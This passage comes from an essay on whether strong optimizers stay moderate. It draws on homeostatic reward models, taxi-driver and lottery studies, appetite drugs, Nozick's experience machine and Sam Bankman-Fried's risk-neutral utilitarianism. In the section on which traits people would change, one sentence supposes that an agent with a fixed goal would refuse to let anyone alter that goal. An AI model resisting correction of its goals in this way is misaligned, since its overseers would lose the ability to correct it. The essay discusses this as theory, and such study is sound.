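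But unlimited means can also make a limit more necessary. Schmidtz borrows an example from the philosopher John Pollock, in which an immortal owns a bottle of wine that improves so quickly that waiting one more day is always worthwhile. Unlike a mortal, an immortal has no last day, so one who insisted on the best day would never drink the wine. A sensible immortal would pick a date, such as New Year's Eve, and open the bottle then.

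### A motive with a set point

Hunger and thirst are the clearest cases of wants that stop. The body keeps quantities such as blood sugar and temperature within narrow limits, a process known as homeostasis. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, combine this with the theory of how animals learn from rewards. Each quantity hᵢ has an ideal level, or set point, hᵢ*. An animal's drive D measures how far it is from all its set points together:

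D = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

Here n and m are constants, with n greater than m and m greater than one. The reward r from eating or drinking something is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

r = D(before) − D(after)

For example, if n is 4, m is 2 and the animal is short only of food, its drive is the square of the shortage. An animal five units short has a drive of 25. One unit of food reduces its drive to 16, for a reward of 9.

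| Units short of the set point | Reward for the next unit |
|---|---|
| 5 | 9 |
| 4 | 7 |
| 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 0 | −1 |

Once the animal is full, more food is a punishment. Other needs also make food less rewarding. The first unit of food is worth only 5.7 if the animal is also five units short of water, and 1.8 if it is ten units short. Keramati and Gutkin point out that real motives compete this way, since hunger suppresses sexual behaviour and a lack of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus.

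They prove that, as long as the animal gives less weight to later rewards than to sooner ones, the behaviour that collects the most reward is also the behaviour that keeps it closest to its set points. So an animal that optimized this reward perfectly would still stop eating when it was full. Greater skill would make it better at finding food but wouldn't make it want more. This is a good example of what optimists have in mind, because the moderation comes from the goal and doesn't depend on the animal being bad at pursuing it.

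The mechanism can go wrong. An animal has to judge food before digesting it, so its brain estimates the effect from taste and smell. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that animals seek saccharin, which has no calories, because its taste makes this estimate wrong. They also add a bonus T, which doesn't depend on need, to the reward for very tasty food. If T is 4 in the example above, the animal eats two units past its set point before another unit becomes unpleasant. Their simulated animals also settled at a stable level above the set point. Intake would have no limit only if the bonus kept up with the growing discomfort.

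The link between the model and the brain is still incomplete. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) applied the model to salt craving, and lists how to observe the drive function as an open problem. The model also describes bodily needs, and no organ measures whether a person has enough money or influence.

### Food and safety on a large scale

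Animals also prepare for needs they don't have yet. Keramati and Gutkin describe an experiment in which experimenters gave animals a signal every day, then injected them with alcohol. Alcohol lowers body temperature, and on the first day the animals' temperature fell sharply. Over eight days the fall gradually disappeared, because the animals had learned to warm themselves when the signal came. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the signal without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal.

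People can put enormous effort into preparing for future needs. One reader used this to argue against nostalgebraist's claim that humans have no fixed goal that governs everything else. The reader argued that people never stop wanting food, warmth and safety, and that it is very hard to talk them out of it. They farm, work for wages, build houses and write safety regulations to meet these wants. The reader thought it obvious that humanity would transform huge parts of the world, and even kill on a planetary scale, to be slightly safer from bodily harm. The reader thought humanity would do such things only sometimes for its other values.

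Another commenter replied that people do starve themselves or become martyrs for a cause, so bodily needs don't always come first. The reader admitted overstating the point, but still thought these needs were much harder to change than most others. Someone else asked why anyone would commit massive crimes for a marginal gain, and nobody in the thread gave a good answer.

The scale of farming is weak evidence that anyone's appetite is unlimited. Eight billion people would need a vast amount of farmland even if each ate a moderate amount and then stopped. As farming has become more productive, rich countries have moved nearly all their workers into other jobs rather than produce food without limit, as one would expect if people want only a certain amount of food.

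Security is harder to satisfy than hunger because, like the agent that could keep checking its ten objects, a person can never be certain of it. A full stomach today doesn't guarantee one in twenty years, and a person can always save a little more or build a higher wall. Most people do some of this and then get on with other things. Governments have far larger budgets, and some have sought safety by building arsenals that could destroy most of the world's cities. Rivalry explains part of that, but the reader was right that a modest want can lead to something extreme when whoever is responsible for meeting it has great power and can never be sure it has been met.

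### When a cab driver goes home

Many New York taxi drivers lease a cab for a twelve-hour shift at a fixed fee, keep the fares and stop when they like. This gives economists an unusual chance to see people decide that they have earned enough.

In 1997 Colin Camerer, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and Richard Thaler used three sets of records to compare cab drivers' hours with their average hourly earnings on the same day. Drivers worked less on days when they earned more per hour. Among inexperienced drivers the elasticity averaged about −1, so they worked about 10% less when hourly earnings were 10% higher. We would expect this if each driver aimed for a certain sum, say $240, and went home once he had it.

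Such a target is a poor way to earn money. Suppose a driver makes $20 an hour on Monday and $40 on Tuesday. With a target of $240 a day, he works twelve hours on Monday and six on Tuesday, and earns $480. If he had worked six hours on Monday and twelve on Tuesday, he would have earned $600 for the same eighteen hours. He could also have stayed at home on Monday, worked twelve hours on Tuesday and still earned $480.

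In *Why You Can't Find a Taxi in the Rain*, Farber (2014) tested the idea with electronic records of New York taxi trips from 2009 to 2013. Most drivers worked longer when hourly earnings were higher, even when the rise was unexpected. In the 2015 published version, a third of day-shift drivers and a seventh of night-shift drivers had negative elasticities, meaning they worked less when hourly earnings were higher. New drivers who responded less to higher earnings were more likely to leave the trade, and those who stayed quickly learned to work more when earnings were high.

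Part of the early evidence for having enough may have come from drivers who were new to the job. As they gained experience, they gave up their daily stopping point, as pessimists would expect. But a driver who learns to work longer on good days and stay home on slow ones has become a better optimizer, and he may not want more money overall than he did before.

Farber also shows that a driver's income target can stop mattering when he earns far more per hour than he expected. Suppose a driver expects to make $180 by working nine hours at $20 an hour. He has a typical dislike of long hours and cares twice as much about a dollar below $180 as about a dollar above it. If the rate turns out to be $24, he goes home after seven and a half hours with his $180. If it is $30, the extra pay is worth more to him than the time off, so he works the full nine hours and takes home $270.

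An earlier study by Farber, *Reference-Dependent Preferences and Labor Supply* (2008), found that most shifts ended before the driver reached any such target, and that a driver's target varied widely from day to day. Thakral and Tô (2021), in *Daily Labor Supply and Adaptive Reference Points*, thought that the target might also change during a shift. They used more than 170 million trips from 2013, by over 40,000 drivers, and looked at when during the shift drivers earned their money.

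When a driver finishes a trip after eight and a half hours, his chance of stopping is about 3% higher if he has earned 10% more than usual that day. If all the extra money came in the last hour, his chance of stopping rises by 10%. If it came in the first four hours, his chance of stopping hardly changes. Thakral and Tô estimate that drivers adjust the earnings they expect for the day by about 40% of a surprise within an hour and about 90% within four. On this account, an unexpected $50 at noon would raise what a driver expects by $20 by one o'clock and by $45 by four, so the money would soon do little to make him feel he had earned enough.

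Even that may be an illusion. In *Rethinking Reference Dependence*, Buchholz, Shum and Xu (2025) built a model in which drivers look ahead and have no target, and fitted it to nearly 28 million trips from the summer of 2012. The model reproduces both sets of findings. Drivers take more breaks late in a long shift, which lowers their average hourly earnings and makes it look as though low pay causes long hours. And a big fare often takes a driver out of Manhattan to a place with few passengers, where he can expect to earn little for a while, so it is a good time to go home.

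These results leave very little evidence that cab drivers stop because they are satisfied. Daily targets do seem to exist elsewhere. In *Daily Needs Income Targets and Labor Supply*, Dupas and Robinson studied 257 bicycle taxi drivers in western Kenya, many of whom treated the cash they needed that day as a target. The work is exhausting, and Dupas and Robinson suspect that the drivers use the target to stop themselves from giving up too early. If so, they may use it more often to keep working than to decide they have earned enough.

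### Lottery winners

A driver's good day is worth perhaps $100, and he works again the next day. A lottery prize can be worth years of pay, which lets the winner work less. A windfall is also easier to interpret than a raise, because a raise makes people richer but also increases what they earn for each hour of work.

Economists can compare what different people would do with unearned income. Someone who wanted a fixed sum each year and no more would earn one dollar less for every dollar they received. Someone for whom every dollar was worth as much as the last, as land was for Nora, would go on working exactly as before. For a person more like Omar, suppose that

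U = 100 ln(income) − h²/32

where h is the hours worked each week. This person works 40 hours whatever the wage. If they begin to receive a small unearned income, they give up about 50 cents of earnings for each dollar of it. If it equals half their old pay, they cut their week to about 31 hours.

The American results are similar. Mikhail Golosov and colleagues (2024) used tax records to compare state lottery winners with people who won later. On average, an extra dollar of unearned income in a year reduced earnings by about 50 cents. Because people also paid less tax on their lower earnings, their spending rose by about 60 cents.

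David Cesarini and colleagues (2017) found a smaller response in Sweden, where they compared lottery players who had the same chance of winning. Winners reduced their yearly earnings by about 1% of the prize, so someone who won a million kronor earned around 11,000 less each year. The reduction began immediately, lasted, and was similar across sexes, ages and levels of education. According to their model, someone who wins 100 kronor at age 20 will earn 17 kronor less over the rest of their life, while someone who wins it at 60 will earn 4 kronor less.

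Winners in both countries split their gains between free time and purchases, and most kept working. This gives the optimists some support, since people with more money and time mostly seem to have had more of the things that make up an ordinary life. But few behaved as if they had reached a fixed sum that was enough. Omar never reaches one either, and he would respond much as the Americans did.

The studies can't rule out a want like Nora's. Most prizes multiply a person's wealth by much less than a thousand, and many winners are still well within the range in which Nora and Omar live alike. Rare cases are also hard to detect in averages. If one winner in a thousand put everything into a single cause, the effect on average earnings would be too small to notice. People who keep their jobs after winning may like their colleagues or fear boredom, so staying at work doesn't show that they want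 more money.

### Keynes and the fifteen-hour week

Over a century, whole countries have gained far more capability than most lottery prizes provide. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), John Maynard Keynes predicted that the standard of living in advanced countries would be four to eight times higher within a hundred years. He thought people would then have most of what they needed and would work about fifteen hours a week to keep themselves occupied.

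Keynes was right about income, which has risen to within the range he forecast in both Britain and the United States. But the fifteen-hour week he predicted would be about 750 hours a year, and American workers now average about 1,800, down from roughly 2,300 when he wrote. Germans average around 1,340.

Taxi drivers' reactions to permanent fare rises suggest that the wish to trade higher pay for free time may be weak. Farber cites a study of two such rises in New York, in 1996 and 2004, which found an elasticity of −0.2. Buchholz and colleagues estimate a slightly positive response, 0.12, to the 2012 rise. Even if the negative figure held for a fivefold rise in hourly pay, people would work only 28% less. Annual hours would fall from 2,300 in Keynes's day to about 1,670, which is between the present American and German figures.

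The simplest explanation for the gap is that people found more things they wanted to buy. Keynes saw this possibility. He distinguished needs that people feel whatever their neighbours have from needs that they feel only because meeting those needs puts them above their neighbours, and he thought the second kind might be insatiable. Some of the gap has other causes. Many employers offer a full-time job or nothing, people have taken part of their gains as longer education and retirement, and some people enjoy their work.

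Wants can also grow without rivalry. Schmidtz notes that people judge what is good enough by what they expect, so their standards rise as their prospects improve. He understands why someone would aim higher when more becomes possible, but finds it harder to understand why they should stop being satisfied with what used to please them. Simon had already included this tendency in his account of satisficing, and Thakral and Tô's drivers would be an example of it happening very quickly.

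This weakens satiation as a protection against extremes. A woman who always thinks that 10% more would be enough has modest ambitions at any moment, and each raise satisfies her for a while. But after fifty raises of 10%, she has 117 times her original income and would still like a little more. She never planned to become rich, and a test of her current wants would not have revealed at any point how far she would go. By contrast, a plentiful supply of oxygen does not make a person need more of it.

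Slote's hero may be more like her than he seems. He asked only for a comfortable life, but a family that was comfortable in 1930 had no washing machine, antibiotics or holidays abroad. The same wish would cost several times as much today, and he would still think his tastes were simple.

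## Appetite drugs and the choice to alter one's own motives

Winning the lottery changes what people can afford, but they still want roughly the same things. Pessimists think people stay moderate partly because their motives change so little. Someone who could adjust their own motives might strengthen the ones they approved of, weaken the others, and become far more single-minded than anyone is today. Nobody can do this freely, but millions of people now take a drug that weakens one powerful motive, the desire to eat.

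Gallup's *In U.S., GLP-1 Usage Reaches New High* (2026) estimates that 11% of American adults were taking a GLP-1 drug to lose weight in early summer 2026, up from 3% in 2024. Another 4% had taken one and stopped. The main drugs are semaglutide (Ozempic and Wegovy) and tirzepatide (Mounjaro and Zepbound).

### How the drugs reduce appetite

As the stomach stretches during a meal, nerves signal the brainstem. When food reaches the intestine, cells in its wall release hormones that reduce appetite, including GLP-1 (glucagon-like peptide-1) and PYY. Another hormone, ghrelin, rises before meals and makes people hungry. Over longer periods, fat tissue releases leptin, which gives the brain a rough measure of the body's reserves. In the set-point model of hunger, the brain uses signals like these to estimate what the body still needs.

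The body's own GLP-1 breaks down within minutes. Semaglutide activates the same receptors, but the body takes about a week to clear half of each dose, so a weekly injection keeps the receptors active even when the person hasn't eaten. The stomach empties more slowly, and the brain areas that control appetite respond as though food had recently arrived. Tirzepatide also activates the receptors for a second gut hormone, GIP.

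*Weight trajectories after last tirzepatide or semaglutide prescription* reports the main trial results. Patients on semaglutide lost an average of 15% of their weight in 68 weeks, compared with 2.4% on a placebo. Patients on tirzepatide lost 21% in 72 weeks, compared with 3%. In ordinary practice, the losses over a year were smaller, about 8% on semaglutide and 15% on tirzepatide.

People on these drugs don't keep losing weight until they starve, because the body pushes back. Suppose that a drug lowers someone's appetite by A calories a day, and that each kilogram they lose raises their appetite by a calories and lowers the energy they burn by b. (A calorie here is a kilocalorie, as on food labels.) They stop losing weight after L kilograms, when

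A = (a + b)L

If A is 600 and a and b are both 20, they stop losing weight after 15 kilograms. If they then stop taking the drug, they want 300 calories a day more than they did at the start and burn 300 fewer, so the weight comes back. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the drug can reduce a motive without replacing it, so that the old appetite returns when the injections end.

### Food that outruns fullness

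Many people want a weaker appetite because modern food makes it easy to eat too much. Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain* by keeping ten men and ten women on a hospital ward for 28 days. Each volunteer spent two weeks on ultra-processed food, made mostly from cheap industrial ingredients and additives, and two weeks on unprocessed food, in random order. The researchers matched the two menus for calories, sugar, fat, salt and fibre. They offered everyone about twice what they needed and let them eat as much or as little as they liked.

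Participants ate 508 more calories a day on the ultra-processed diet than on the unprocessed one, and gained 0.9 kilograms in two weeks. On the unprocessed diet they lost 0.9 kilograms.

The volunteers rated the two diets about equally pleasant, so better taste doesn't seem to explain why they ate more of the ultra-processed food. They ate the ultra-processed meals faster, and that food, excluding drinks, had about 85% more calories per gram. People may swallow soft food before signals of fullness have had time to build up. The volunteers also had more PYY in their blood at the end of the unprocessed diet than at the end of the ultra-processed one. The ultra-processed menu contained slightly less protein, and Hall and colleagues calculate that up to half of the extra eating could come from people continuing to eat until they had enough of it.

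This looks like the trouble reward models have outside the range of their training. Human satiety developed with food that took some chewing, and it works less well with food that doesn't. But it didn't fail completely. The volunteers ate only about 3,000 of the roughly 5,400 calories on offer, and their daily intake on the ultra-processed diet fell by about 25 calories each day. On the one day a week they spent in a sealed chamber, with a separate menu, they ate almost the same amount on both diets.

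Later trials found smaller effects. In *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines* (2025), 55 adults in England ate a minimally processed diet and an ultra-processed diet for eight weeks each, both following national advice on healthy eating. They lost 2.1% of their weight on the minimally processed diet and 1.1% on the ultra-processed one. *A Critical Review of the Science on “Highly” Processed Food Intake* describes a trial in which 43 young men followed each diet at home for three weeks. Their calorie intake did not differ significantly between the diets, although nobody objectively checked what they ate.

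Food can lead people to eat past the point where they would otherwise stop, but how far depends a lot on the food. The eaters weren't trying to maximize anything, while food companies compare recipes by how well they sell, and a product that people stop eating early tends to sell less. A person with a satiable appetite can still overeat if someone else is searching hard for food that keeps people eating.

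### Buying restraint

Only a minority of people have used a drug to change their appetite, but most of those who chose to do so wanted to reduce it. Doctors prescribe drugs that increase appetite, mainly to patients whose illness has made them dangerously thin, but few healthy people seek these drugs out to enjoy eating more. If people avoided gluttony only because they get full, more of them should want a drug that stops them feeling full. Those who reduced their appetite seem instead to have cared about their health, looks or mobility and used the drug to bring their appetite into line with those goals, which supports the optimists.

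A pessimist could compare this choice to Rob Bensinger's story, in which Alice chains up the werewolf once she is strong enough. A person who quiets their appetite has done something similar to a part of themselves. They are more moderate about food, but they may be pursuing something else harder than before. Food companies had also already made overeating easy, so people had good reason to want a weaker appetite and little reason to want a stronger one. A drug that strengthens a motive people consider too weak, such as ambition, would be a better test.

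Most adults have not chosen the drug. YouGov's *Weight Loss Drugs* (August 2026) found that 28% of Americans were at least somewhat interested in taking semaglutide to lose weight and 48% were not interested at all. These figures don't measure how content people are with their appetites, because the question mentioned nausea and vomiting, many people don't need to lose weight, and 40% thought the drug was somewhat or very unsafe.

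People who start taking GLP-1 drugs often stop. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Discontinuation and Reinitiation of Dual-Labeled GLP-1 Receptor Agonists Among US Adults*, followed 125,474 patients with overweight or obesity. Within a year, 65% of those without type 2 diabetes had stopped, as had 47% of those with it. Among the patients who stopped, 36% of those without diabetes and 47% of those with it started again within the following year.

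The patients who had lost more weight were less likely to stop taking the drug, while those with side effects or low incomes were more likely to. Many probably stopped because the drug was disappointing, unpleasant or too expensive, and not because they had lost enough weight, as the optimist would hope.

Most of the weight then returns. *Resistant and Refractory Obesity* reports that patients in one trial who came off semaglutide had within a year regained about two-thirds of the weight they had lost. West, Scragg and colleagues (2026), in *Weight regain after cessation of medication for weight management*, pooled studies of people who had stopped taking weight-loss drugs and found that they regained weight faster than people did after diet and exercise programmes. *Therapeutic potential of GLP-1 receptor agonists and SGLT2 inhibitors in diabetic neuropathy* cites a recent pooled analysis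 in which people regained about 0.8 kilograms a month after stopping the newer GLP-1 drugs. Soundappan (2026), in *After GLP-1 cessation*, reports that as of December 2026 no single strategy tested on people after they stop has been shown to keep the weight off.

This is hard to explain if motives are mostly learned. Someone who eats small meals for more than a year has plenty of time to form new habits, but most people don't keep those habits once their hunger returns.

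### When thinness is the goal

Weight is a proxy for health, and people can become too thin. Some of the weight that people lose on appetite drugs is muscle, so losing weight doesn't always mean better health. Hunger also normally makes it hard to become dangerously thin, so a drug that reduces hunger weakens one of the motives that would counteract an obsession with weight. This should worry optimists who rely on competing values to prevent extremes, because people can choose to weaken one of them.

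The trials provide little evidence of how often it happens. Body mass index, or BMI, is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres, and obesity begins at 30. A patient who starts with a BMI of 38 and loses 15% of their weight ends at about 32. Most people in that position never reach the point where losing more would be bad for them. Gallup's estimate that American adult obesity fell from 39.9% in 2022 to 36.8% in 2026 doesn't help either, because it only shows that fewer people have a BMI of 30 or more.

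People who start thin and want to be thinner would be more informative, but doctors should normally refuse to prescribe them the drugs. KFF, a health policy research organisation, found that 76% of adults who had taken the drugs got them from their own doctor or a specialist, while 17% mentioned an online provider and 9% a medical spa. Some of these providers may ask fewer questions. We don't know how many users would continue past a healthy weight if nobody could refuse them.

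### Which traits people would change

Appetite may be an easy motive to alter because few people regard it as part of who they are. Riis, Simmons and Goodwin (2008), in *Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals*, asked healthy young people whether they would take drugs to enhance various traits. Participants were less willing to enhance traits they considered more fundamental to the self. Mind Hacks' *Fearing pharmaceutical modifications* (2008) lists the nineteen traits, apparently from least to most fundamental. Reflexes and rote memory come first, self-control is in the middle, and empathy and kindness come last. Participants most commonly worried about authenticity.

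They may have had other reasons. When the economist Robin Hanson discussed the paper on his blog, Overcoming Bias, one commenter suggested that people don't like to admit they lack kindness, and that asking for more would imply they do. Another had imagined being kinder in every encounter, even when their present kindness was about right, and disliked the idea, but much preferred the idea of being more sensitive to when kindness was called for.

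Some people may object more to taking a pill to change someone's motives than to the change itself. *What drives public attitudes towards moral bioenhancement and why it matters* describes an American study in which 293 people read about a thirteen-year-old bully who was offered a programme to increase empathy. The programme used a pill in some versions and a video game in others. Respondents disapproved of biomedical methods but were open to other ways of improving the child.

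Pessimists can accept all of this, because an agent with a fixed goal would also want a better memory and refuse to let anyone alter the goal. The pattern is still good news if the values people protect are the ones that keep them moderate. A woman who improved her concentration and left her kindness alone would be more capable but would have the same reasons not to hurt people.

Riis and colleagues also showed participants advertising taglines for the drugs. When a tagline presented a drug as enabling rather than enhancing the person's fundamental self, people became more interested in changing a fundamental trait, and their preference for changing less fundamental ones disappeared. The drugs were imaginary, but if a slogan can remove people's reluctance to change fundamental traits, that reluctance would offer weak protection against a long series of changes that each felt like becoming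 more oneself.

### The experience machine

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they wanted and make them believe that everything was real. He thought people would refuse to plug in, and many philosophers concluded that people value contact with reality as well as pleasure. Plugging in for life would be about as extreme a pursuit of pleasure as anyone could attempt, so the refusal looks like strong evidence that people avoid extremes because they hold many values.

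In 2010, Felipe De Brigard, then a graduate student in philosophy, reversed the question. In The Chronicle of Higher Education's retelling, a man comes to your door, apologizes for a mistake, and tells you that your whole life so far has been a computer program. He asks whether you would like to be unplugged.

De Brigard gave variants of this to groups of 24 students. In the machine, 87% chose to stay when told they were really prisoners in a maximum-security jail, half when told they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco, and 46% when told nothing about their real lives. If contact with reality mattered above all else, nearly everyone in the last two groups should have left.

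De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still argues that status quo bias, a preference for things as they are, and a dislike of risk may explain such choices. He adds that people find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life. The philosopher Basil Smith objected that the students were also being asked to give up their friends and families. Someone who stays for people they love is attached to more than familiarity, even if those people turn out to be simulated.

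Dan Weijers then tried to measure each influence separately. In his survey, 84% of students refused Nozick's original machine. Removing distractions from the story lowered refusals by 16 percentage points, and asking what a stranger should do lowered them by another 12. In the last version, the stranger had already spent half his life in the machine and half in reality, without noticing the switches, so neither option was the status quo. Refusals fell by 12 more points, leaving a slight majority in favour of the machine.

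The status quo therefore explains part of the refusal, but a large minority still preferred reality when the status quo favoured neither option. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* also discusses the objection that philosophers are better judges of such a case than students, because they have practice in setting aside irrelevant details.

Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) replaced the experience machine with pills, which brings the question closer to GLP-1 drugs. About three in ten of their participants said they would use the machine, but just over half would take a pill that gave them similar experiences, and even more would take one that improved their general functioning. People seem much more willing to change themselves when they can keep the rest of their lives.

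Neither explanation accounts well for attachment to the status quo. It can keep people moderate without being one of their values, and even strong optimizers might have it. But it makes people resist large changes more than small ones. Someone who would never plug into an experience machine for life might accept an hour in the evening, get used to it, and later see no great harm in two.

### From a weekly injection to rewriting oneself

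People who take GLP-1 drugs keep their other motives and can use them to judge the result. Suppose Ruth starts taking semaglutide and finds after three months that she misses looking forward to dinner. She still cares about pleasure and company as much as before, so she can decide that the drug isn't worth it. She stops her injections, and her appetite returns within weeks.

Now suppose she could permanently reduce her wish for company, because it keeps interrupting her work. If this turns out to be a mistake, she will have weakened the motive most likely to make her notice it. Once she spends fewer evenings out, she may see her need for rest as the main obstacle to her work and reduce that next. She could end up with a life she would have rejected at the start, even though each step seemed sensible when she took it.

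Ruth might foresee this. If she values her friends now, a future in which she neglects them is bad by her present standards, however happy she would be with it later. That gives her the same reason to refuse the first change that a single-minded agent would have to protect its goal. People are tempted to edit a motive when they think of it as a nuisance, as many do with hunger. But a wish for company can also feel like a nuisance in the week before a deadline, and a permanent change would outlast the deadline.

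Medical supervision also limits what people can choose. Regulators approve these drugs to treat illness, so the available changes are mostly ones that other people already consider improvements. A drug that made ambition insatiable would be hard to get approved because it wouldn't treat a recognized illness. The popularity of semaglutide is therefore good evidence that people will use some control over a troublesome motive to restrain it, but poor evidence about what they would do with control over all their motives, especially if they couldn't undo the changes.

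## Sam Bankman-Fried and others who maximized one principle

Some people try to argue themselves into having only one motive. They decide that a single principle explains everything worth caring about, and treat their other desires as means to it or as mistakes. Optimists expect this to be rare because those other desires are hard to override, while pessimists expect it to be rare because few people have the skill and self-control to do it fully.

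Sam Bankman-Fried, the best-known recent example, founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, became a billionaire in his twenties and said he would give most of the money away. The economist Tyler Cowen interviewed him in January 2022, ten months before FTX collapsed, for Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (2022). Bankman-Fried agreed that he was a fairly pure Benthamite, a utilitarian who, like the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, measures welfare by happiness alone. He also felt very strongly that a Benthamite should be neutral about risk, judging a gamble with other people's welfare only by its average result.

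### Double or nothing

Cowen then described a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance that everything disappears. He asked whether Bankman-Fried would play, and keep playing. Bankman-Fried questioned whether the second Earth would really be an addition, since people from the first might have settled it anyway, and how anyone could know the odds. But he accepted the game as a pure hypothetical. When Cowen suggested that repeated play would end in nonexistence, Bankman-Fried answered that it might end in "an enormously valuable existence."

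Each round multiplies the expected number of Earths by 0.51 × 2, or 1.02, and multiplies the chance that anything survives by 0.51.

| Rounds | Chance that anything is left | Earths if it is | Expected number of Earths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 2 | 1.02 |
| 5 | 3.5% | 32 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 0.12% | 1,024 | 1.22 |
| 20 | 1 in 700,000 | 1,048,576 | 1.49 |

After ten rounds, the expected value is up 22%, but the chance of having anything left is about 0.1%. A risk-neutral player would never stop, because each round raises the expected value by another 2%, and a player who never stops is certain to lose everything.

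Now suppose that someone values Earths by their logarithm, as Omar valued his home. If losing a round left a fraction f of what they had, they would play only if

0.51 ln 2 + 0.49 ln f > 0

This requires f to be at least 0.49, so they would refuse the bet unless losing left about half the Earth. As f approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, so no prize could make up for the risk. If the stake were money, which they could divide, they would bet 2% of it each round.

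Bankman-Fried's arithmetic was correct. If a second Earth full of happy people is worth exactly as much as the first, and nothing else matters, the bet is a good one. Most people would refuse it because they also care about things that a second Earth can't replace, such as their children.

He had a better case for taking risks with money for donations. *Clarifications on diminishing returns and risk aversion in giving* discusses a choice between a certain $1 billion and a 10% chance of $15 billion. Someone who would spend the money on themselves should take the certain billion. If they start with $100,000 and value wealth by its natural logarithm, the certain billion raises that value by 9.2, while the gamble raises it by only 1.2 on average. But a donor can keep finding strangers to help, so the fifteenth billion may do nearly as much good as the first, and the gamble, which pays $1.5 billion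 on average, may be the better choice.

This argument works best for a small donor, whose losses hardly affect the total that a cause receives. By 2022 Bankman-Fried was the largest single source of money committed to effective altruist and longtermist projects, according to 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation for people who want to do good. His ruin would take away much of what those projects expected to spend, including the first and most useful dollars. The argument is weakest for a bet that stakes the Earth, because there would be no other donors to offset the loss.

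### What he did, and why

FTX failed in November 2022, when it could not return its customers' deposits. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud the next year, and a judge later sentenced him to 25 years in prison. An appeals court upheld the conviction and the sentence in June 2026 (McGreevy, 2026, *Convicted crypto fraudster seeking Trump pardon loses bid*). Bankman-Fried had argued that he could have repaid the customers in full. The court held that this didn't matter, given the strength of the evidence against him, and upheld an order to forfeit $11 billion (Law360, *2nd Circ. Backs Bankman-Fried's 25-Year Fraud Conviction*).

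The courts established what Bankman-Fried did but not his deeper motives. He may have applied the logic of Cowen's game to other people's money. He may have wanted wealth and influence and used utilitarianism as a flattering reason to pursue them. Or he may have covered up a loss that he expected to win back. If he believed he could repay everyone, his error was overconfidence, not a knowing acceptance of the 49% chance of ruin in Cowen's game.

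Caroline Ellison, who had run Sam Bankman-Fried's trading firm, testified that he rejected the usual utilitarian justifications for rules against lying and stealing. Her testimony suggests that he sincerely held a principle that led to terrible results. But in messages to a reporter days after the bankruptcy, he agreed that much of his talk about ethics had been a front. Neither piece of evidence is very strong, because Ellison was cooperating with prosecutors and Bankman-Fried was writing in the middle of a disaster.

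Even by his own account, Bankman-Fried didn't run his whole life by calculation. He told Cowen that he had spent six months trying to become a vegetarian. Each day he went to the cafeteria, thought for four minutes about which vegetarian dish he wanted, and bought a steak and cheese sandwich. He succeeded only when he told a friend that he was a vegetarian and stopped deciding case by case. He didn't object in principle to eating meat from animals with happy lives, but he didn't want to work out at every dinner how the animal had lived. He followed a flat rule because the calculation was too tiring, as a pessimist would expect.

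### Karnofsky's warning

Two months before FTX collapsed, Karnofsky (2022), one of effective altruism's leading funders, warned about the movement's central idea in *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous*. He argued that maximizing anything means setting everything else aside for it, which is a terrible idea unless one is sure it is the right thing to maximize. Effective altruists can't be sure, because they can't define or measure good reliably and disagree about it among themselves.

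He described what would happen if they followed the idea without reservations. Some would break promises or mislead donors whenever that seemed to do more good. Even if 80% of the movement's utilitarians concluded that their theory favours honesty, the other 20% could make the community noticeably dishonest, and honesty would then work less well for everyone else. A person who derived every action from one principle would tend to be a bad friend, unwilling to be inconvenienced when a friend needed help.

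Karnofsky thought the movement mostly avoided these problems because its members, like other people, had broad and mixed values. He found their writing much more "maximizy" than their behaviour. The typical member took a job at an organisation with an unusual mission, gave an unusual amount to charity, perhaps became a vegan, and otherwise lived much as they would have anyway.

One reader replied that most of the pressures on members already pushed them towards moderation. Besides the wish to get along with others, the reader listed an ordinary moral upbringing, the desire for a normal family life, and the fear of being badly wrong in a way nobody else was. The reader found only a few weaker pressures towards extremes, such as the wish to seem hardcore and the movement's appeal to people who like to follow arguments wherever they lead.

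This testimony comes from two people who knew the movement well and had reasons to think well of it, and neither gave any counts. Karnofsky said after the collapse that he was less reassured. But their account of typical members doesn't depend on the most famous member, and it suggests that people can sincerely profess a single principle and still live by many values.

### How several values become one

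In *Value systematization*, Richard Ngo offers an account of how people arrive at such a principle. He describes an agent coming to see its existing values as special cases of a simpler and broader one, which he compares to physicists coming to see Newton's mechanics as a special case of relativity.

Unlike a new physical theory, which has to fit observations, a new value only has to fit the values a person already holds. Ngo thinks people trade this fit, which he calls conservatism, against simplicity. Utilitarians care far more about simplicity, so they accept conclusions that most people reject. Other people simplify less, such as when they extend concern for their family to strangers or combine a dozen separate worries about rivers and forests into environmentalism.

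Ngo also mentions that a child's wish to win games can become a wish for large-scale achievement. The broader value seems like a natural extension of the old one, but it could make a person much less moderate, because a card game ends when somebody wins, while a person can always achieve more.

A commenter asked why anyone would make the switch. Someone who cares about three things and notices that a fourth would produce all of them still cares about the three. They might use the fourth as a quick guide and check now and then that it still serves the others. Ngo answered that people's original values often give no clear instructions. For example, many people think it right to pull a lever that diverts a runaway trolley from five people towards one, and wrong to push a man in front of it. They may also think that using a lever instead of one's hands makes no moral difference. A broader principle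 can resolve the conflict, but adopting it may change the person's old judgements a great deal.

Someone else in the discussion pointed out that people can also resolve a conflict by adding an exception. Chess players do this as they improve, so they end up with more rules, and more specific ones. If moral skill grows in the same way, a wiser person might have more principles than a foolish one. A third commenter objected that chess players can add exceptions because the exceptions all serve one aim, winning.

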